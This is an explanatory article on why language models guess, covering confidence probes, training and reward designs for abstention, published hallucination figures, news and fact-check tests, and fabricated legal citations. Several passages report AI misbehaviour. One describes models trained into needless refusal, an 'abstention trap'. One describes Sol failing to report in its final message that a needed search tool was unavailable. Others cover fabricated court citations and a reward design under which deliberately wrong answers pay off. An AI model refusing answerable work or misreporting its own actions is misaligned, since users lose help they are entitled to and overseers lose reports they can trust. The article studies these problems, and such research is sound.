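When nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, it can have a small calibration error even if it is poor at telling which are right. On SimpleQA Verified, the first model would have an error of zero if it stated 6.6% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the probe's AUROC on that dataset was only about 0.63.

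The probe was much better at identifying questions the model could answer than at choosing among its answers to one question. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.65, and choosing the answer it scored highest worked about as well as taking a majority vote. Asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture, the model once answered York with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, so the probe's score of 66% for York was better but still too high.

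A successful probe doesn't show that the model knows what it doesn't know and fails to admit it, because the probe learns from thousands of labelled examples and activations also contain superficial information about the input. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a passage answered a question. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B achieved 92% and 87% accuracy, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable questions. A classifier that received only the number of words in the question and the passage achieved 95%. On SQuAD 2.0, the probes reached 89% and 87%, while simple text classifiers were close to chance at 51–54%, so the activations there contained more useful information than length or vocabulary.

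Even a signal that does not depend on such shortcuts may not affect the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Gemma 3 27B, using multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they shifted its activations furthest towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they shifted them furthest towards high confidence.

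The model therefore uses something like confidence to decide whether to answer. However, the questions it still answered at the low-confidence extreme were only slightly easier for it. It got 59.2% of them right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly everything. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern without any intervention. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions, but it got only 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

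Kumaran's probes of the newer Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Right after the model had answered, and before it was told that it could abstain, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. The internal state that leads a model to answer or abstain can thus be clear but only loosely related to whether the model knows the answer.

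### Transfer to new kinds of question

A practical warning system has to work on questions unlike those used to build it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) builds a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the probe transferred better to other datasets after its threshold was adjusted on examples from them.

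Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in their own test, in which a short scenario contained either the necessary evidence or an irrelevant sentence. Within each new scenario, the probes ranked the versions with evidence above the others almost perfectly. But with the threshold from training, the probes for Qwen and Gemma classified only 64% and 59% of cases correctly. Resetting the threshold using other scenarios raised accuracy to 90% and 92%. A classifier based on single words did even better, so the task does not show that the probes detected understanding.

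The choice of training examples also affects how well a probe ranks questions, and changing the threshold can't fix that. One unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 is about the Western Bloc, but its passage is about the Eastern Bloc. Zhang and colleagues trained some probes with such passages and others with the passages deleted from the unanswerable examples. On new questions with passages, the first group had an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen and 0.934 for Gemma, compared with 0.923 and 0.904 for the second. Deleting the passages lets a probe succeed in training by detecting only whether a passage is present, which helps little when the passage is about the wrong subject.

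Nguyen and colleagues' classifier transferred moderately well to two new datasets, HotpotQA and SelfAware. Without further training, it was more accurate than the sign of the margin on both datasets for all ten original models. The researchers also trained new classifiers for two larger models on the original datasets. Across all twelve models, the classifiers' accuracy was 86–95% on HotpotQA and 73–80% on SelfAware. However, the margin alone achieved 82–92% on HotpotQA, and SelfAware's two groups of questions differ in style as well as answerability, so neither result proves a general ability to detect missing knowledge.

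The probe developed by Xi and colleagues transferred less well from factual questions to mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its scores still helped to rank answers by their chance of being right, but they were no longer calibrated. A developer can recalibrate the scores with labelled examples of the new kind of question. No such examples exist for a kind of question that nobody anticipated, so a threshold chosen for familiar questions may let confident errors through or reject correct answers.

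## Training models to say they do not know

Developers can use probes and confidence scores to look for signs of uncertainty without changing the model. They can also train the model to say when it is uncertain. This training provides evidence about why models guess. If changing only the reward makes a model abstain more, its guessing must be at least partly a learned habit.

### Labelling what a model already knows

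*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) attributes hallucination partly to instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that uses questions paired with good answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and training it to reproduce them teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the fact.

To fix this, the researchers based the training data on what the model already knew. The pretrained model first answered every training question once. Questions where its answer matched the reference went into a "certain" set, and the rest went into an "uncertain" set. The researchers then wrote out each question with its correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model was sure, ending with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. After ordinary fine-tuning on this text, the model answers a question and then completes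 the words "I am" with "sure" or "unsure".

A single attempt doesn't reliably show whether a model knows the answer, because it may have guessed correctly. On a four-option exam such as MMLU, guesses are right a quarter of the time, and the original method labels those questions "sure". A variant asks each question ten times, calculates the entropy of the answers and labels the half with the highest entropy "unsure". It was better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU.

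### Rewards that make abstaining pay

Reinforcement learning needs no such labels, because the reward itself can make abstention worthwhile. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a reward that depends on a confidence threshold $\tau$:

$$R_\tau = \begin{cases} 1-\tau & \text{for a correct answer} \\ -\tau & \text{for a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{for abstaining} \end{cases}$$

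This rescales the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-\tau$ on average. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. An answer with a 90% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.25.

In an early round of experiments, they trained some models with this reward and others with the usual right-or-wrong reward. They then scored all the models by $R_\tau$, averaged over thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google.

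| Model | TriviaQA, usual reward | TriviaQA, errors penalised | NQ-Open, usual reward | NQ-Open, errors penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.133 | +0.034 | −0.347 | −0.037 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.136 | −0.004 | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.371 | −0.034 | −0.498 | −0.043 |

The reward clearly matters, so guessing is partly learned. But only Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA scored above zero, which is what a model would score if it never answered. Most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer less often, which is easier than learning which questions to answer.

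TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) explains that this sets the same threshold for every question: answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining with the share of the model's attempts at a question that succeed. Abstaining earns +1 if all of them fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

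These rewards can teach a model to abstain too often. The model typically answers each question several times, and the algorithm reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions. Under TruthRL's rewards the average is −0.75, well below the score for abstaining, so the algorithm reinforces the abstentions. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups like this one dominated the early training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that the model fell into an "abstention trap" before it had explored correct answers it could have learned to give.

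The opposite problem arises when none of the eight responses abstains. A right answer then scores one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold, so the algorithm receives the same signal as under the usual reward. A model that never abstains in practice therefore can't learn to do so from the penalty.

Damani and colleagues (2025) took another route, which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes. They reward correctness and also apply the Brier score to the confidence the model states. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ as the stated confidence and $w$ as a weight, such a reward has the form

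$$r = y - w\,(q-y)^2$$

The expected penalty for an answer is smallest when $q$ equals the true chance that the answer is right. With $w = 0.5$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.405 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.02 if it stated 20%.

*Abstention as an Action* adds that correctness must carry more weight than the confidence score. Suppose $w$ is 2 and the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. Giving that answer with an honest confidence of 20% earns 0.2 − 0.32, or −0.12, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by answering wrongly. With $w = 0.5$, the honest answer earns 0.12 on average and is the better choice.

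Developers can also reward a model for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model receives a fixed reward if it abandons a question partway through its reasoning, and developers can adjust that reward to control how often it does so.

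### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to refusals

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses only solvable problems, on which "I don't know" never earns a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect by training four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the answer was unknown. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training.

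The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the model only when it refused to answer them. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from the numbers 1 to 69. The unsolvable version leaves out the starting point, so the erased number could also be 21, from 18 to 52, or 37, from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unsolvable problems, the same model worked out that the list's starting point and length were unknown, and replied "I don't know."

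| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused: ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable | MATH-500 accuracy: ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable | AMC 2023 accuracy: ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% | 57% | 47% |
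| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy fell slightly on most sets of solvable problems and more on AMC 2023, a contest with only 40 problems. Needless refusals may not explain the larger drop, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points there although it had hardly learned to refuse. Training on larger shares of unsolvable problems reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unsolvable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B across the solvable sets fell from about 55% to 45%, and that of Llama from 36% to 25%.

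Some of the training data also trained the model to give the wrong response. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found about 13% faulty, for instance because the problem was still solvable. The reward also still favours guessing on problems the model recognises as solvable, because a wrong answer carries no penalty.

Refusals fell much more than in Tülu 3, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that a similar stage of training lowered abstention by only a point or two. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and on the rest of its training.

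### Training the model or checking its answers

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a separate answer selector, which decides whether to show each answer without changing the answering model. To build the selector, they had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each and marked the 8,000 answers right or wrong. They trained a copy of the model with a small set of additional weights to predict these marks from the question and answer, then calibrated its predictions on 500 other questions. The system shows an answer if its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

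The simpler alternative was a filter that asks the original model whether its proposed answer is true, as Kadavath and colleagues did, and calibrates the result on the same 500 questions. The table gives results for 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, combining thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
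| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to +0.009 |
| Original model with calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Answer selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector gave more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Almost all of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter released only two answers and the selector released 20.9%. At the looser threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, with error rates of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter.

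Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but it did not beat the filter, which needs little compute. The four versions differed, among other things, in how many responses the algorithm compared at once and whether the penalty varied with the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes gave a consistent gain, because each helped in some of the three repetitions and hurt in others. The threshold also had little effect on the trained models. In the two versions trained on every question at several thresholds, raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points.

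This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, a quarter of the number used for the selector. Terven and colleagues also note that TruthRL reported success with a different set-up. The results more strongly support trying a selector first on a small budget, since training three selectors took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24.

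### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

People who use a commercial model through its public interface can't change its weights or reward, but they can describe a reward in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Answering with confidence $p$ has an expected score of $2p-1$, which is higher than the score for abstaining only if $p$ is above 70%. They also asked the models to give a confidence figure and to follow five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

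To find out what the abstentions cost, the researchers asked for a best guess after each one. A good policy holds back answers that would have been wrong and keeps those that would have been right. GPT-5 mini gave these results on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among the answers | Wrong answers held back | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
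| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Showing only the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |

When simply invited to abstain, GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its right answers, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM kept far more right answers, although for GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse than simply ranking answers by stated confidence. Across three models, it separated wrong answers from right ones 28.7% better on average than the best alternative that answered as many questions.

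GPT-5 mini responded to the payoffs but chose poorly when to answer. It should have answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, but just 64.5% of its answers were right. Under the announced rules, it would have earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by never answering. So a prompt can change how readily a model guesses, but the model still has to judge how likely it is to be right.

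### Less precise answers

A model that answers "I don't know" withholds any partial knowledge it has. It may not know the day Einstein was born but still know the year, in which case "1879" is more useful than either a guess at the date or "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion weights to give less specific answers when they are less confident.

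For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, researchers in one study collected 20 answers from the model and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. If the answers gave different days in 1879, for example, they trained the model on its own answers rewritten to give only the year. If enough answers were usable but no value was shared by at least 16, they trained it to say "I don't know". The method never checks these values against the truth, so a model that consistently gives the wrong year will learn to state it as confidently as a correct one.

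A fair score has to reward precision, or a model could succeed by naming only the century. Ellinger and Groh gave −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for none, and for a correct date

$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/\Omega)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)}$$

where $\Omega$ is the length in years of the period named. The exact day earns 1, the year 0.54, the decade 0.36 and the century 0.18. Suppose a model is 50% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year. Giving the day earns 0 on average, and giving the year earns about 0.46.

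On dates, training raised this score for every model, by 0.18 to 0.77. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, but this is less impressive because a correct year counted as accurate even when the full date was available. A stricter baseline shortens all of the original model's answers to whichever fixed level of precision scored best. The trained models beat this baseline in several cases but not all, so some of the benefit came from being vaguer on every question.

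### Beyond the questions used in training

Training is most useful if the caution it teaches extends to questions it did not include. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained models on half of the subject areas in their two datasets and tested them on the other half. Models trained with R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than models given ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. With R-Tuning, the largest model, LLaMA-13B, did much better on both datasets, while LLaMA-7B did worse on one.

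On three sets of unanswerable questions, the R-Tuned models refused 87–99%, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused between 1% and 35%. After training that included unsolvable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, up from 1%, although that training contained no unanswerable questions outside mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

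That conclusion goes too far because these tests contained only unanswerable questions. A model that had learned to refuse most questions outside mathematics would have done equally well. Shi and colleagues did test for needless refusals in mathematics, where accuracy held up, but they included no answerable factual questions. The result does show that refusals learned in one narrow area can spread to many others.

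Terven and colleagues got less encouraging results on NQ-Open, using questions that do have answers. Their selector, trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, still ranked answers better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. As with the probes, the threshold carried over less well than the ranking. Of the answers the selector released, 43% were wrong, and its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than never answering.

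That figure looks worse than it should because the strict grading counted an answer as correct only if it matched one of the listed wordings. In a sample of responses from both datasets, a reviewer assisted by ChatGPT found that 40 of 62 answers marked wrong were correct. The researchers did not draw this sample at random, so the proportion doesn't apply to the whole test. Correcting the reviewed cases brought the selector's score on NQ-Open to about −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

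Training models to give less precise answers also carried over, to some extent, to other questions. On SimpleQA and two other sets of questions, all four of Ellinger and Groh's models gave vaguer answers than before more often where the original model had been less confident. On kinds of fact left out of the training, the three smaller models' answers compared favourably with those of the original models under a rule that ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors.

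### OpenAI's figures for its own models

Developers say little about how they train models to abstain, but they publish results, and these worsened in 2025. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, the reasoning model o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on PersonQA, OpenAI's test about public figures, more than twice the rate of the earlier o1. That would fit the effect Shi and colleagues found, though it doesn't establish the cause.

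The newer figures are much better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, gives the model a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies that these numbers changed twice within about a day. The first version gave 4.2% for Astra, and a version from later that afternoon gave 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. By the next evening, the rates were back at 4.2% and 12.2%.

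OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. It described its changes as fixes to give the best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected that the company might be rerunning tests under different conditions to get better scores. They also complained that the accompanying safety document hardly describes the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI considered late changes normal, but wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score.

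The dispute casts more doubt on the size of the improvement than on whether there was one. Astra's rate was about two thirds lower than Sol's in one version and almost four fifths lower in the other. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that independent tests by Artificial Analysis also found a large fall. But without the questions or the grading rules, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what a rate of 4.2% means for a user.

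OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use. In another test, the models had to do a task that needed a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol left this out of its final message ten times as often as Astra did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so these results can't show how much the change in grading contributed.

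## Errors and admissions of ignorance in everyday use

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's internal tests, but they can test the products people use. These products add web search and hidden instructions to a model, so a wrong answer may come from a bad web page rather than a gap in the training data. Developers can also change any part of a product without notice.

### The same questions every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria. These included consistency, transparency (which included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty) and timeliness (which included whether it recognised that its knowledge might be out of date). The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek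 and Grok, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only "a handful of cases". For instance, several models correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on other days.

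Many errors concerned facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. A model that relies on older training text will make this mistake unless it searches the web or warns that its information may be out of date. Gemini made a different kind of error when asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

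Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened. His remark describes the wording and does not measure calibration. But it means that someone who asked the football question only once, on a day when the answer was wrong, would have had no warning.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that Mesut Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims and asked ten times whether each was true. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. About 80% of its answers were right, which is 60% of the way from the 50% expected by chance to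 a perfect score. The "D" in the headline comes from this 60% score, which adjusts for guessing.

In Full Fact's daily test, however, a chatbot's answer may have changed because it found different web pages or because its developer updated it overnight, rather than because the model was uncertain.

### Questions about the news

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They used the free versions, and broadcasters that normally blocked the assistants from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

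The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, so the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the share with major accuracy errors as 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in fewer than 25%. In an earlier BBC study, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the new study was lower, at 37%, ASIS International reports.

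A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists both an over-confident tone and refusing legitimate news questions among the assistants' faults. An assistant may refuse for reasons other than ignorance. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that before the 2024 British election, Gemini often declined questions about the election while ChatGPT generally answered them. That looks more like company policy on a sensitive subject than a difference in what the two models knew.

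Admissions of ignorance seem to be rare where no such policy applies. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models with more than 22,000 realistic questions about public services. The models tried to answer every question and rarely admitted that they did not know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The consumer organisation Which? asked a question about savings that gave the annual tax-free allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure, TechRound reports.

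The EBU was looking for ways to repeat its study regularly. Newer tests by other groups are hard to compare with it. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain a buried error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Anthropic responded that it would welcome seeing the data.

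Two other tests from 2026 seem to conflict. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and they did surprisingly well. But Full Fact asked models about claims it was checking, just before it published its findings, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models mistook an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window for a real one.

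Timing may explain part of the difference. Full Fact questioned the models before its own article could appear in search results, and some models corrected themselves only after Full Fact published it. NPR asked about stories that had been circulating for up to eight months, so chatbots were more likely to find a reliable account. If this is right, search helps least with breaking news, before anyone has published the correct answer.

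### Invented citations in court

American lawyers cite cases in a form such as "In re Bernal, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000)", which gives the case name, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year. Legal text contains so many citations that a model can easily learn the form and fill in each part with something plausible. But only a record of the decision can establish that a case exists, and a model without that record can still produce a citation.

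Invented citations are unusually clear evidence of a model answering beyond its knowledge, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, while readers may disagree about whether a summary is misleading. The citation format also has no place to express doubt, so an invented citation looks as certain as a real one.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public tracker of court decisions, reports that the lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written these too, and the copies cited more invented cases. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

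A request for a case that supports an argument also has a false premise if no such case exists. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a multiple-choice version of this problem. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, and asked which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the case was cited for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made a sixth option, "none", correct. Six language models still chose one of the five holdings in 38% to 86% of those questions. The models ran with low reasoning settings or no reasoning, so the results may understate their ability.

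Jev, a model built to return a probability for each option, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the questions that had no correct holding. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the questions that had one, while each of the six language models did so in fewer than 8%.

### What the court tracker counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His tracker had about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 12 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

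A figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 also circulates. It can't be right if the tracker had only 1,492 US cases in October. It is close to the worldwide total of 1,633 that freeCodeCamp gives for late June, so it is probably a worldwide count mislabeled as a US one.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in the tracker, which classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. People representing themselves, rather than lawyers, are responsible for most of the filings. They account for 885 of the US entries and, according to Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64 of 100 British entries. Lee warns that his collection includes suspected and disputed cases. Judges have made such errors too. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a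 case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a nonexistent decision, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

The number of recorded cases tripled in less than a year, but this does not mean that models became three times as unreliable. One can think of the count as a product:

$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times e \times u \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, and $e$ is the share whose drafts contain a false citation. $u$ is the share of those drafts that the filer fails to correct, and $d$ is the share of uncorrected drafts that lead to a decision in the tracker. Suppose there are 100,000 filings, $e$ is 10%, $u$ is 20% and $d$ is 50%. The tracker gains 1,000 cases. If the number of filings then triples while $e$ halves, the tracker gains 1,500.

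Nobody knows $N$, but it is probably rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that in a survey of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026, 96% used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share $d$ may be rising too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

The share $u$ depends on the filer. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop checking as AI becomes more accurate. There would then be fewer errors, but a larger share of them would go undetected.

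Only controlled tests can isolate $e$. Demir cites one that found that invented citations did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, with GPT-5.1 doing worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. That result does not cover the GPT-6 models. The tracker can't provide data on them either, because most of its entries do not identify the tool. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 117 do.

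The tracker also leaves out good behaviour, because courts do not write about it when a chatbot says it knows of no case supporting an argument. Counts of incidents therefore show that a failure happens and what harm it does, but not how often models admit ignorance.

### Doubt in real conversations

Logs of ordinary conversations include the uneventful exchanges that incident counts miss. They also contain real people's reactions, unlike the conversations in HalluHard, where a model plays the user. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message, from chats that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute up to October 2025. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

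Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Some of the missing links may have been visible to the user and lost when the chat was saved. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases and carried on in the rest. Both requests for support and disputes tended to follow expressions of uncertainty, and the tendency was slightly stronger for requests. Users seem to react only weakly to doubt, and the logs aren't enough to establish that the wording caused the reaction.

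The logs also don't record whether an answer was right or whether the user looked it up elsewhere. Human annotators can add labels for whether answers were right. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) describes a collection of real chats with the hallucinations marked, though the chats are with older models.

A test with known answers better shows how well a hedge, such as "probably" or "I think", signals a wrong answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Together with the paper's error rates, these figures imply that out of every 100 answers, about 44 were wrong and 56 were right, and that models hedged about 11 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones. A user who ignored every hedged answer would avoid a quarter of the errors, but 40% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

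The models were no better at flagging questions that left out a necessary detail, such as which person or place was meant. When they answered such a question instead of asking for clarification, they stated their assumption or mentioned the missing detail only 5.7% of the time.

Wording affects whether people trust an answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) showed participants a geography question and the first words of a reply, such as "It is most likely", and asked whether they would use the answer or look it up later. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded replies than on weak or moderate ones. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. That result would be expected if hedges appeared almost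 as often with right answers as with wrong ones.

Users may also dislike an honest refusal more than a false answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses, some correct and some deliberately false. The system refused never, occasionally or often, depending on the group. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare.

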